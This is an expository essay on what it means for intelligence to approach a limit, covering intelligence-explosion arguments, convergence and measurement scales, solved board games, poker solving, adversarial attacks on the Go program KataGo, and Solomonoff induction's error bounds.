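# Intelligence in the limit: what it would mean for a mind to approach an ideal of capability

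## What it means for a mind to approach a limit

A limit claim about intelligence describes what a mind does as some quantity, such as computing power, data, time or training, grows without end. One example is that a program with enough computing power would play chess perfectly. Another is that a learner with enough evidence ends up predicting as well as the evidence allows. An ideal agent is the agent such a claim describes, whether or not it could exist.

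People who think about very capable machines turn to ideal agents because nobody can yet inspect the machines themselves. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, describes two ways of learning something about superhuman systems in advance. One is to extrapolate from today's systems, which goes wrong if later systems turn out to be different in kind. The other is to use a theoretical limit to put an upper bound on their capability, but that limit may be very far above anything that anyone builds.

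### Where the question comes from

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then of a baby Newton, and finally asking it to design a larger and cheaper successor. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it had none. He had in mind a low ceiling, where machines translate and compose at great speed but their work looks uninspired next to that of gifted people. His estimate leaves open whether a ceiling exists far above human intelligence.

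*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the lasting definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The definition compares the machine only with humans and includes no best possible machine.

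In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) restated Good's reasoning as an explicit argument about a chain of systems, each more intelligent than its maker by at least a fixed amount. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) broadly agreed but objected that Chalmers had not defined intelligence, and that until someone does, it is unclear what an intelligence explosion would mean. Intelligence might grow without limit, or it might approach an upper bound. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a few terms.

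### Agents, environments and policies

An agent is something that acts, and its environment is whatever it acts on and observes. In tic-tac-toe, the agent is one of the players, and the environment is the board, the rules and the opponent. A policy is a rule that picks each action based on the history so far. For tic-tac-toe, one could write the policy as a long table with a move for every position. A score is a number that grades a policy in an environment. Genewein and colleagues treat scoring as part of the environment, which gives the agent a numerical reward at each step. When chance affects the result, the score is an average over the possible outcomes.

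A policy does not specify how long the agent takes to think. Two programs may give identical replies to identical histories while one runs a thousand times faster, and Hutter asks whether the faster one is more intelligent. Chalmers stipulates that speed alone does not count, though this is a little harder to accept in extreme cases. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he imagines a being that does five years of Manhattan Project work in one second, and he concedes that what counts as "intelligence" here is partly a matter of choice. Much of the difficulty goes away if the environment contains a clock, because a program that is still calculating when its time runs out fails to move and so has a different policy from one that moves in time.

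### The parts of a limit claim

A complete claim that a mind approaches a limit has five parts: what is measured, what grows, whether the measured quantity has a bound, whether anything reaches that bound, and how fast the gap closes.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time on independent tosses, and an agent that does not know this guesses each toss by picking whichever side has come up more often so far. As it sees more tosses, its chance of guessing the next one correctly approaches an upper bound of 0.7. No policy can do better, because the likelier side comes up only 70% of the time. The agent never quite reaches 0.7, since there is always some chance that an unlucky run has put tails ahead, but that chance shrinks exponentially and is below one in ten thousand after 100 tosses.

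In this toy example, even an ideal agent is right only 70% of the time. An agent that always guesses heads reaches that score immediately without learning anything, so it beats the learner on this coin, though it would do badly on a coin with the opposite bias. Calling an agent "the best" therefore means little until we specify which environments count.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad requires anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion to specify what quantity will grow and what kind of growth it will be. The quantity need not be intelligence. Chalmers shows that his argument for an explosion works for any capacity that helps create systems with more of that capacity, such as programming ability. But the conclusion then covers only programming ability and whatever correlates with it, and he grants that how much that includes is an open question. A theorem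 about the limit of one capacity is therefore evidence about another only if someone has shown how the two are connected.

### No bound, a bound reached, a bound only approached

In a game where a player names a whole number n and receives n points, capability has no upper bound, and every player could have done better by naming a larger number.

In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, either side can force a draw but neither can force a win. Many policies achieve this draw, and all of them are optimal play, meaning play that secures the best result a player can guarantee against every opponent. Ordinary children reach this bound. Hutter remarks that in a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, no behaviour could be more intelligent than optimal play, however fast the players became.

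In a variant of the first game, naming n scores 1 − 1/n, so naming 2 scores 0.5, naming 10 scores 0.9 and naming 1,000 scores 0.999. No move scores 1, but for any target below 1, some move beats it. The number 1 is therefore the supremum of the scores, the smallest number that none of them exceeds. This game has no ideal player, because whatever number a player names, the next one up scores more. Players can still get as close to the supremum as they like, and anyone who names 1,000 or more is within 0.001 of it.

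In a more troublesome variant, the player can wait for as many rounds as it likes before stopping. It scores 1 − 1/n for stopping in round n and 0 for never stopping, so stopping one round later always scores higher. The scores of the policies "stop in round 10", "stop in round 1,000" and so on approach 1, but the policies themselves converge on "never stop", which scores 0. Anyone who defines an ideal agent as the limit of better and better agents therefore has to check that its score is the limit of their scores.

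A mind may also fall short of a bound even when a best policy exists. In chess, the best policy is to search to the end of the game, but this takes too much computation. Incomputability is a deeper obstacle. A problem is incomputable if no program halts with the answer, however much time and memory it has. The standard example is counting how many programs of a given length eventually halt, which no single program can do for every length. One can approach the answer from below by running all the programs of a given length side by side and counting those that have stopped. The count never falls and eventually becomes correct, but no general method can recognise when this has happened or put a computable limit on the wait. AIXI, an ideal agent defined by Hutter, gets the highest score on one formal scale of intelligence from 0 to 1, but it is incomputable. Hutter concludes that real machines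 could get closer and closer to its score without ever reaching it.

A mind's intelligence can keep increasing forever without passing a fixed limit. Chalmers considers a series of machine generations in which intelligence rises by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Each generation is more intelligent than the one that made it, but the combined gains never take intelligence beyond about 1.21 times the starting level.

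The rate of convergence, meaning how large the gap still is after a given amount of time, data or compute (the number of elementary operations available), matters at least as much as the limit. In the game that pays 1 − 1/n, halving the gap requires doubling n. If the gap were 1/2ⁿ, adding one to n would halve it. If the gap were one divided by the base-10 logarithm of n, reducing it to 0.1 would require n to be ten billion, and reducing it to 0.01 would require a 1 followed by a hundred zeros. The limit is the same in all three cases. Changing any finite stretch of a sequence doesn't change its limit, so a claim about a limit without a rate is compatible with anything happening for the first million years. The rates in this field can be discouraging. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing compute for merely linear gains in intelligence.

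### When two quantities grow

Real agents have several resources and demands that grow together, although "in the limit" usually suggests that only one thing is growing. Suppose an agent with n units of memory has been running for t units of time, and its score is n/(n + t) because the longer it runs, the more it has to remember. The score tends to 1 if memory grows while time stays fixed, but to 0 if time grows while memory stays fixed. An agent with 1,000 units of memory scores about 0.99 at time 10 and about 0.001 at time one million.

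So this agent has no single score for unlimited memory and unlimited time. The limit is 1 if memory goes to infinity first and 0 if time does. If both grow together, the score depends on their relative rates. It stays at one half if memory always equals time, approaches 1 if memory grows as the square of time, and approaches 0 if memory grows as the square root of time. A claim about an agent with "unlimited resources" is therefore incomplete without the order of the limits or the relative growth rates.

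The formula depends only on the ratio of memory to time, so doubling both changes nothing. Hutter makes a similar observation about speed. If the agent and its environment both run faster by the same factor, their interaction stays the same. If only the environment speeds up, the agent receives more information per action but has less chance to process it. If only the agent speeds up, it can think for longer about less information. He suspects that more information or more thinking eventually stops helping if the other doesn't also increase, since there should be a limit to how much information a mind of fixed computing power can use and perhaps, though he is less sure, to how much thinking can extract from limited information.

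### One task at a time, or all tasks at once

Suppose tasks come in sizes k = 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and that after time t an agent scores t/(t + k) on a task of size k. Its score on any given task tends to 1 as t grows, but at every time t it still scores close to 0 on sufficiently large tasks.

At any given time, the agent still fails almost completely on large enough tasks. At t = 1,000, it scores 0.99 on a task of size 10, 0.5 on a task of size 1,000, and about 0.001 on a task of size one million. The time it needs to score 0.99 is 99 times the size of the task, and because there is no largest task, there is no time by which it has reached 0.99 on all of them. The agent's scores converge pointwise, which means that for every task there is a time after which it does well. They do not converge uniformly, which would require a single time after which it does well on every task. These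 two claims are easy to confuse in casual prose.

Averaging gives a different result again. Suppose the task of size k has weight 1/2ᵏ, so that the weights add up to 1 and small tasks count most. The weighted average score is about 0.39 at time 1 and 0.84 at time 10, and it tends to 1 over time. The agent still fails almost completely on infinitely many tasks at every moment, but those tasks have hardly any weight. A high average over infinitely many tasks therefore depends partly on the choice of weights.

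### What a change of scale alters

Hutter shows that whether intelligence is bounded depends partly on how we measure it. Suppose perfect chess has intelligence I = 1, and the best program at time t, for t below 1, has intelligence t. Its intelligence approaches 1, so there is no explosion. If we instead measure the same programs by 1/(1 − I), a program at 0.9 scores 10, one at 0.99 scores 100, and one at 0.999 scores 1,000. The score goes to infinity as t approaches 1, even though each program plays the same chess as before and the ranking doesn't change.

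Applying the same formula to the game that pays 1 − 1/n turns each payoff into n, which gives the game without a bound. The two games differ only in how the score is written. Whether a best player exists does not change under any rescaling of this kind. On every scale, tic-tac-toe has a best player and the two number-naming games have none. Rescaling can change ratios, whether steps are equal, and whether growth is steady or accelerating.

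This rescaling is harmless when applied to an agent's final score, after all averaging over chance, but it can change which policy is best when applied to the individual rewards the agent is trying to collect. For example, a sure 0.9 is better on average than an even chance of 0.99 or 0. After rescaling, the choice is between a sure 10 and an even chance of 100 or 1, and the gamble is better, with an average of 50.5.

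Chalmers noted that for any measure on which his argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to the argument on the grounds that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because each generation must exceed the last by at least a fixed amount. He is formally right, but the size of the increases depends on the scale. The payoffs 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 rise by shrinking steps, but they can be rescaled to 2, 3, 4, which rise by equal steps, so the same machines can satisfy the definition on one scale and violate it on another. Chalmers's remedy is to admit only measures that agree well enough with intuitive judgements of intelligence. This is reasonable, though it relies on intuition for cases far outside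 anyone's experience.

Thorstad makes the point with transistors. The best circuits had 3,500 of them in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so if intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. He asks what notion of intelligence could make that true and still support conclusions about godlike machines. The question is fair, but it also raises a problem for his own evidence. He cites findings that exponential growth in compute has produced only linear gains in, among other things, Elo ratings at chess and Go. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in odds.

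Hutter prefers the original scale for chess because he considers a program at t + 0.001 only slightly more intelligent than one at t. This argument rests on intuition, and he admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous. He also gives the best reason to doubt it, which is that in a society of agents all close to the maximum, a tiny advantage might decide who survives, as split seconds decide a race. How much the last small gains below a bound matter depends on what the agents are competing for, which the score alone does not measure. It is also unknown where humans stand on such a scale. Hutter doubts that they are already close to the best achievable, but says he cannot rule it out.

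## Perfect play in chess, checkers, poker and Go

Board games are the clearest case of a claim about the limit of capability, because the rules define the ideal exactly. The same short procedure defines perfect play in tic-tac-toe and in chess, but it takes so much longer to run for chess that nobody plays chess perfectly, as people do tic-tac-toe.

### Working backwards from the end

The procedure is backward induction, which starts from finished games and works back to the opening. Suppose two players, First and Second, play a three-move game. First moves, then Second, then First again, with two options each time, so there are eight possible endings. For First, a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. From left to right, the endings score 0, −1, −1, −1, 1, −1, 0 and −1.

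The calculation starts at the last move, where First picks the higher of each pair of endings, so the four positions before that move are worth 0, −1, 1 and 0. One move earlier, Second wants First's score to be low and picks the lower of each pair, so the left half of the tree is worth −1 and the right half 0. First therefore goes right at the start, and best play gives a draw. One ending is a win for First, but First reaches it only if Second blunders.

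The calculation didn't need all eight endings. Once we know that going right is worth a draw, and that on the left Second has a reply worth −1, the other endings on the left can't change First's choice. Alpha-beta search, the standard algorithm of game-playing programs, skips such branches. With b options per move and d moves, there are about bᵈ lines of play. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) gives the square root of that number as alpha-beta's best case. For ten options and twenty moves, that is ten billion lines instead of a hundred billion billion.

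Backward induction also proves that every finite two-player game with opposed interests and no hidden information has a value, a result v such that First has a policy that always gets at least v and Second has a policy that never concedes more than v. The value of a finished game is its score. Suppose every position with at most n moves left has a value. Every move from a position with n + 1 moves left leads to one of these positions, so the player to move can pick the best of them, which gives the current position a value too. Repeating this step eventually gives the opening position a value. In chess, this means that either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force a draw, but the proof doesn't show which.

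Perfect play is defined only for an exact set of rules, including the rules that keep a game finite. In Go, players take turns to place stones on a grid, capture stones they surround, and score the area they control. They could keep recapturing the same stone forever, a situation called ko, unless the rules stop them. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, found that the choice of rule can change the game's value. On a 4×7 board, the first player wins all 28 points under one common set of conventions, but wins by only 12 if the rules forbid repeating any earlier whole-board position. A line of play previously published as optimal under the first set of rules is not optimal under the second, because the second player's reply at move 26 misses a move that would hold the first player to a 3-point win.

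### Which games people have solved

Researchers distinguish three degrees of solving a game. An ultra-weak solution gives only the value of the opening position. In the board game Hex, for instance, mathematicians know that the first player can force a win, but nobody knows how to do so on large boards. A weak solution adds a policy that achieves that value. A strong solution gives the value of every position that can arise.

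Tic-tac-toe has 765 positions, according to a 2007 news report by Kenneth Chang, and a strong solution fits on a sheet of paper. Connect Four has at most about 10¹⁴ positions. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) describes a strong solution for the standard board, in which generating every reachable position takes under four hours and 32 GB of memory.

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many to list, so Schaeffer and colleagues worked from both ends of the game. They computed whether each of the 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer was a win, a loss or a draw, starting with one piece on the board, then two, and so on. A second group of programs searched forward from the opening until they reached positions in this database. The work began in 1989, stopped in 1996 because the problem was still too hard, and resumed in 2001 on faster machines.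 By 2007, the team had proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

The opening move 09-13 shows how the values combine. White has seven replies. The team proved that 22-17 leads to a draw and that the other six give Black at least a draw. White therefore has nothing better than 22-17, so 09-13 is a draw. A lower bound was enough for the other six replies, and savings like this made the proof feasible. The stored proof has about 10⁷ positions, each backed by a search of about 10⁷ more, so the team searched roughly 10¹⁴ positions, or one in five million of those possible in checkers.

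Othello is much larger, with about 10²⁸ positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, used a strong existing program to guess the values of positions with 36 empty squares. He then chose a set of these positions that would prove the opening was a draw if every guess in the set was right, and a computer cluster solved them exactly. Where a guess was wrong, he replaced it with the true value and chose a new set, repeating this until no positions remained to check. Othello turned out to be a draw too, and human experts had already guessed the result of both games.

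Chess has exact solutions only for its endings. Programs build endgame tables backwards from checkmate, and each table needs the results for every simpler ending that a capture or promotion can produce. *Op1*, a 2026 announcement from the free chess server Lichess, gives about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ legal positions with seven pieces, for which complete tables exist, and 3.8 × 10¹⁶ with eight. The new eight-piece tables cover 1.3% of the eight-piece positions, but these make up about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach. Lichess thinks a full eight-piece set is some way off, although a 2026 forum post, *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, describes a program for computing one with at most 128 GB of memory and many terabytes of disk.

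The tables show how hard perfect play is for humans. In 1976, Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi drew an ending that was a win for White. Analysts needed about thirty years to establish convincingly that Black had only one drawing move in a 1984 ending between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov.

Go has been solved exactly only on tiny boards. Kharma and Schintke solved 5×5, where the first player wins all 25 points, in 16 minutes on six processor threads. The previous best under the same rule took 5.25 hours, though on slower hardware. They also solved boards of up to 30 points, some of which nobody had solved under any rules. On boards with at least two rows, the work grows about tenfold for every two or three extra points, and they estimate that 6×6 would take at least 50 days on one of their machines. If that growth continued up to the full 361-point board, which is a crude assumption,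 solving it would take at least 10¹¹⁰ times the work of a 30-point board. Hutter suspects that the universe holds enough matter to compute perfect chess but not perfect Go.

The table compares these games. The figure for the whole of chess is an estimate by the computer scientist John Tromp, and the figure for Go comes from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022).

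| Game | Positions | Extent of the solution | Result of perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 765 | every position | draw |
| Connect Four | at most about 10¹⁴ | every position | first player wins |
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | a policy from the opening | draw |
| Othello | about 10²⁸ | a policy from the opening | draw |
| Chess with seven pieces | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | every position | depends on the position |
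| Chess with eight pieces | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3% of positions | depends on the position |
| Chess, whole game | about 5 × 10⁴⁴ | none | unknown |
| Go, 19×19 | about 10¹⁷² | none | unknown |

### Optimal play is not the same as winning by the most

The checkers proof gives a strategy that never loses, but it doesn't necessarily show how to win if the opponent makes a losing mistake. Optimal play only guarantees the result a player can get against the best opponent, so this isn't a defect in the proof.

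The difference is easy to calculate in rock-paper-scissors. The players move at the same time, so backward induction can't pick a best move, but the game still has a value if players may choose at random. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability averages 0 against any opponent, and no policy can guarantee a higher average.

Now suppose the opponent plays rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each. The optimal policy still averages 0. Always playing paper wins 60% of rounds and loses 20%, for an average gain of 0.4 points per round, or 400 points over 1,000 rounds. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, paper loses every time. One compromise is to play paper in 10% of rounds and choose among all three moves with equal probability in the rest. This gains an average of 0.04 points per round against the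 original opponent and loses at most 0.1 per round on average against any opponent.

Exploitability measures this risk. It is the amount above the value of the game that an opponent can win with the best response to a fixed policy. In this example, it is 0 for the optimal policy, 1 for always playing paper, 0.1 for the compromise, and 0.4 for the policy of the opponent who favours rock.

The same gap appears in games without hidden information. In tic-tac-toe, opening in a corner and opening in the centre both lead to a draw with best play, so they have the same value and both are optimal. But seven of the eight possible replies to a corner opening lose, compared with four of the eight replies to a centre opening. The corner is therefore clearly better against someone who replies at random.

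Poker has hidden cards and a very large number of possible situations. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) announced that they had "essentially weakly solved" the two-player game with fixed bet sizes. According to lecture slides from Swarthmore College, this game has 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets, which are situations as seen by one player, who can't see the other's cards.

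The algorithm, CFR+, plays against itself. For every action in every situation, it keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the policy in use. This total is called regret. CFR+ chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret and resets negative totals to zero, so that an action returns to play as soon as it starts to do well. In a two-player game, the policy averaged over all rounds becomes less and less exploitable. The standard upper bound on exploitability for this family of algorithms shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds, although CFR+ usually does much better.

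Against any opponent, the final policy loses on average less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced opening bets) per hand. The dealer's advantage is about a tenth of a big blind. According to the Swarthmore College slides, the policy would still have a 5% chance of finishing ahead after a lifetime of play against an opponent using the best possible counter-strategy. An earlier program, Polaris, could lose roughly a quarter of a big bet per game, hundreds of times as much. Nobody has reached the ideal exactly in this game, but there is a proven bound on the remaining gap, whereas no such bound exists for the strongest chess or Go programs.

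### What an Elo rating measures

Chess and Go programs have Elo ratings. A player rated D points above another has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a draw counts as half a win. Ratings are calculated from results within a pool of players. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any prediction, so the scale has no fixed number for perfect play.

A perfect player's rating would depend on the other players in the pool. Suppose a game is a draw with best play, and a program plays it flawlessly except in one kind of position that turns up in one game out of a hundred. A perfect player would win that game and draw the rest, scoring 50.5% and rating only three or four points higher than the program. An opponent who knew how to steer every game into the bad position would win all of them.

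A perfect player could have a lower rating than a fallible one. A policy that draws every game and never exploits a mistake is still optimal, but in a pool of beginners it would have a beginner's rating. A program that beat the same beginners 99% of the time would be rated about 800 points higher, even if a strong opponent could beat it easily. A single number also can't represent a cycle. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, all three end up with the same rating, even though their games are one-sided.

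Draws between top chess engines have a similar problem, since the draw rate depends heavily on the openings, even when the players stay the same. From the normal starting position these engines draw the great majority of their games, so testers often begin from lopsided openings. In a test posted in a 2026 forum thread, *Tablebase suggestion*, the engine Stockfish played 50,000 games from such openings against a copy of itself that could consult six-piece endgame tables. They drew 45% of the games.

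If chess is a draw, two perfect engines will draw every game from the normal start, so a high draw rate is some evidence of strong play. But engines can also draw because they share a blind spot and neither punishes the other's mistakes. If chess is a win for White, every drawn game contains an error. In the Stockfish test, perfect knowledge of endings with six pieces or fewer added 1.26 Elo points, with a margin of error of 1.46. The engine may already play those endings almost perfectly, or its mistakes may seldom matter against a near-copy, and the rating difference can't distinguish between these explanations.

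### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Wang and colleagues looked for such a blind spot in Go by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by playing against itself. KataGo chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search, whose size researchers measure in visits per move.

The attackers trained a second network, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies instead of assuming good ones. Training began against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary started to win.

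The first adversary used 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early. A simple rule against premature passing stopped this adversary completely. The attackers then used about 14% of KataGo's training compute to train a second adversary against the repaired program. This one let KataGo build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

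The second adversary won every game against KataGo without search. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. The adversary won 82% of 50 games against KataGo at one million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

The adversary is bad at Go. Amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo, which beats the amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned its strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

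These results put a high lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. With the colours shared equally, two perfect players would each win half their games, so an opponent that wins 97% is close to the maximum. KataGo was still superhuman, since it beat the people it played, but a near-optimal player is one that no possible opponent could beat much more than half the time.

Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an unexploitable policy. But an adversary could still exploit KataGo after it had trained for the equivalent of over 15,000 days on one graphics processor. A search that reached the end of every line would also find the right move, whatever the network's errors, but giving KataGo about 2,400 times as much search only reduced the adversary's win rate from 97% to 72%. Both guarantees may hold in the limit, but they gave little protection at the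 scale anyone had reached.

Exploitability is a property of a fixed policy, so the right test is to let an attacker practise endlessly against a frozen opponent, one that can't learn from its defeats. This may seem unfair as a comparison between Go players, because a human champion frozen and copied in the same way would presumably have weaknesses too. The kind of mistake also matters, since a novice can learn to avoid this one in a short lesson.

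### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a variant of the same attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the developer's training against ring positions, which they tested in later KataGo networks that had received more than twice as much of it. The second was nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. Third, to check whether the network's design was to blame, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points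 directly. They trained new adversaries against each defence.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
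| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones when the ban on repeating positions forbids the recapture it needs. KataGo trained under that ban, and its network receives input marking the moves the ban makes illegal. The other attacks were all variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but a network that had learned to handle one often failed on the next.

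The defences partly worked. After the nine rounds, the separately trained attacker won most games at 512 visits but hardly any at 4,096, and the defender almost always beat the attackers it had already met. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them, so the researchers think that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program. No such program existed when they wrote, and *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites the attacks on KataGo as evidence that programs trained in this way are imperfect.

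## Solomonoff's ideal predictor

The rules of a board game define perfect play, but a predictor has to infer the process that produces its data from past observations. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal way of doing this, now known as Solomonoff induction, and in 1978 he proved an upper bound on its total error. Solomonoff induction is the standard account of what learning from data would achieve with unlimited memory and computing time.

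In the simplest version, the data are an endless sequence of bits. At each step, the predictor gives a probability that the next bit is 1, then receives that bit.

### Every program gets a weight

Solomonoff treated every computer program as a hypothesis about the data. Suppose we choose a program for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run every program, by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The chance of getting a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ), which is about one in a thousand for a 10-bit program and one in a million for a 20-bit program. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the machine's output starts with the string x. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes it as the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all programs whose output starts with x.

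M(x) is high for strings that have short programs. A short program can print a million ones, but a typical record of a million coin tosses has no program much shorter than the record itself. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. That program alone contributes 2^(−K(x)) to M(x), so M(x) is at least this large. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* that M(x) is often close to this value because longer programs add little.

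A toy machine with five programs shows how evidence changes the weights. No program is the beginning of another, so a sequence of coin tosses can begin with at most one of them, and the weights add up to no more than 1. In this example, the data are 0101.

| Program | Length in bits | Weight | Output | First bit that contradicts the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8/32 | 000000… | second |
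| B | 2 | 8/32 | 111111… | first |
| C | 3 | 4/32 | 010101… | none |
| D | 4 | 2/32 | 011011… | third |
| E | 5 | 1/32 | 010010… | fourth |

Before any data arrive, the four programs that start with 0 have a combined weight of 15/32 and B has 8/32, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 15/23, or 65%. The first bit is 0, which eliminates B. A has 8/15 of the remaining weight, so the predictor gives another 0 a probability of 53%. The second bit is 1, which eliminates A. C and E output 0 next and D outputs 1, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 5/7, or 71%. The third bit is 0, which eliminates D. C has four times the weight of E, so the predictor gives 1 a probability of 80%. The fourth bit is 1, which leaves only C.

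This is ordinary Bayesian updating. Evidence removes the programs it contradicts and leaves the relative weights of the others alone.

A real universal machine has infinitely many programs, including some that print 01 a thousand times and then something else. These keep a little weight, so the predictor grows increasingly confident of C's pattern without becoming certain. Other programs print 0101 and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* deals with these by dividing the weight of each possible next bit by the total weight of the two, so that their probabilities add up to 1.

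The universal prior needs no separate treatment for random data, because a program can keep reading coin tosses while it runs and use them to generate random output, such as the tosses of a biased coin. The prior is therefore also a weighted average of all computable probability distributions, in which a distribution ν has a weight of about 2^(−K(ν)).

### A bound on the total error

Suppose that a computable distribution μ generates the bits, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program for it. The error at each step is the difference between the true probability that the next bit is 1 and the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives. The expected sum of the squared errors over the whole infinite sequence is at most (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ), or about 0.35 K(μ). Hutter states the bound in this form, but his derivation also includes an additive constant that doesn't depend on the length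 of the sequence, which the figures below ignore. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound twice as large because it adds up the squared errors for both possible bits, which are equal.

The proof has three steps. First, μ is one of the distributions in the average and has a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)), so M gives every string at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. The natural logarithm of the ratio of μ's probability to M's is therefore at most K(μ) · ln 2, however long the string. Second, the expected value of this logarithm is a sum with one term per prediction. Each term is a relative entropy, which measures how far the predicted probability is from the true one. Third, each term is at least twice the squared error. If the true probability is 0.7 and the prediction is 0.6, the relative entropy is 0.0216 and twice the squared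 error is 0.02. Twice the total squared error is therefore at most K(μ) · ln 2.

If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347. An error of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 35,000 over an infinite sequence. For errors of 0.01 or more, the limit is about 3.5 million.

A finite total also means that the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, as *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* points out. Over the first million steps, the average squared error is at most 0.00035, and this bound falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps. But the theorem doesn't determine when the large errors occur, so the error at any single step can still be large. For example, a source that behaves like a fair coin for a billion steps and then prints only ones has a short program,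 yet the predictor makes large errors just after the billionth step, with no sign of them in its earlier predictions.

For a computable sequence without any randomness, a simpler argument limits the number of wrong guesses. Suppose the predictor always guesses the bit with more weight behind it. Each wrong guess then removes at least half of the remaining weight, and *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* uses this intuition to explain the method's strength. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and the true program always keeps its weight of 2^(−K), so the predictor can be wrong at most K times. In the toy example, C's weight of 1/8 allows three wrong guesses, and the predictor makes one, on the second bit.

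This argument relies on keeping all the programs. A predictor that follows only the shortest surviving program may eliminate just one program with each wrong guess, and its error bound is exponentially worse. The argument also relies on the predictor seeing the true outcome. Suppose a sequence repeats one of 1,024 symbols forever. Naming the symbol takes 10 bits, and a predictor that sees it once can predict the rest. If the predictor is told only whether its guess was right, it may make 1,023 wrong guesses before it finds the symbol.

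When the data are random, even someone who knows μ keeps making mistakes, so the fair test of the ideal predictor is how many more it makes. Hutter compared two predictors that guess at random in proportion to their probabilities, one using μ and the other using the universal prior. If the predictor using μ is expected to make E mistakes, the one using the universal prior is expected to make fewer than H + √(2EH) more, where H is about K(μ) · ln 2. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, H is about 693. The expected excess is then at most about 38,000 mistakes, or 4%, when E is a million, and at most 0.12% when E is a billion. Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extends both the convergence and the error bounds to sequences over any finite set of symbols.

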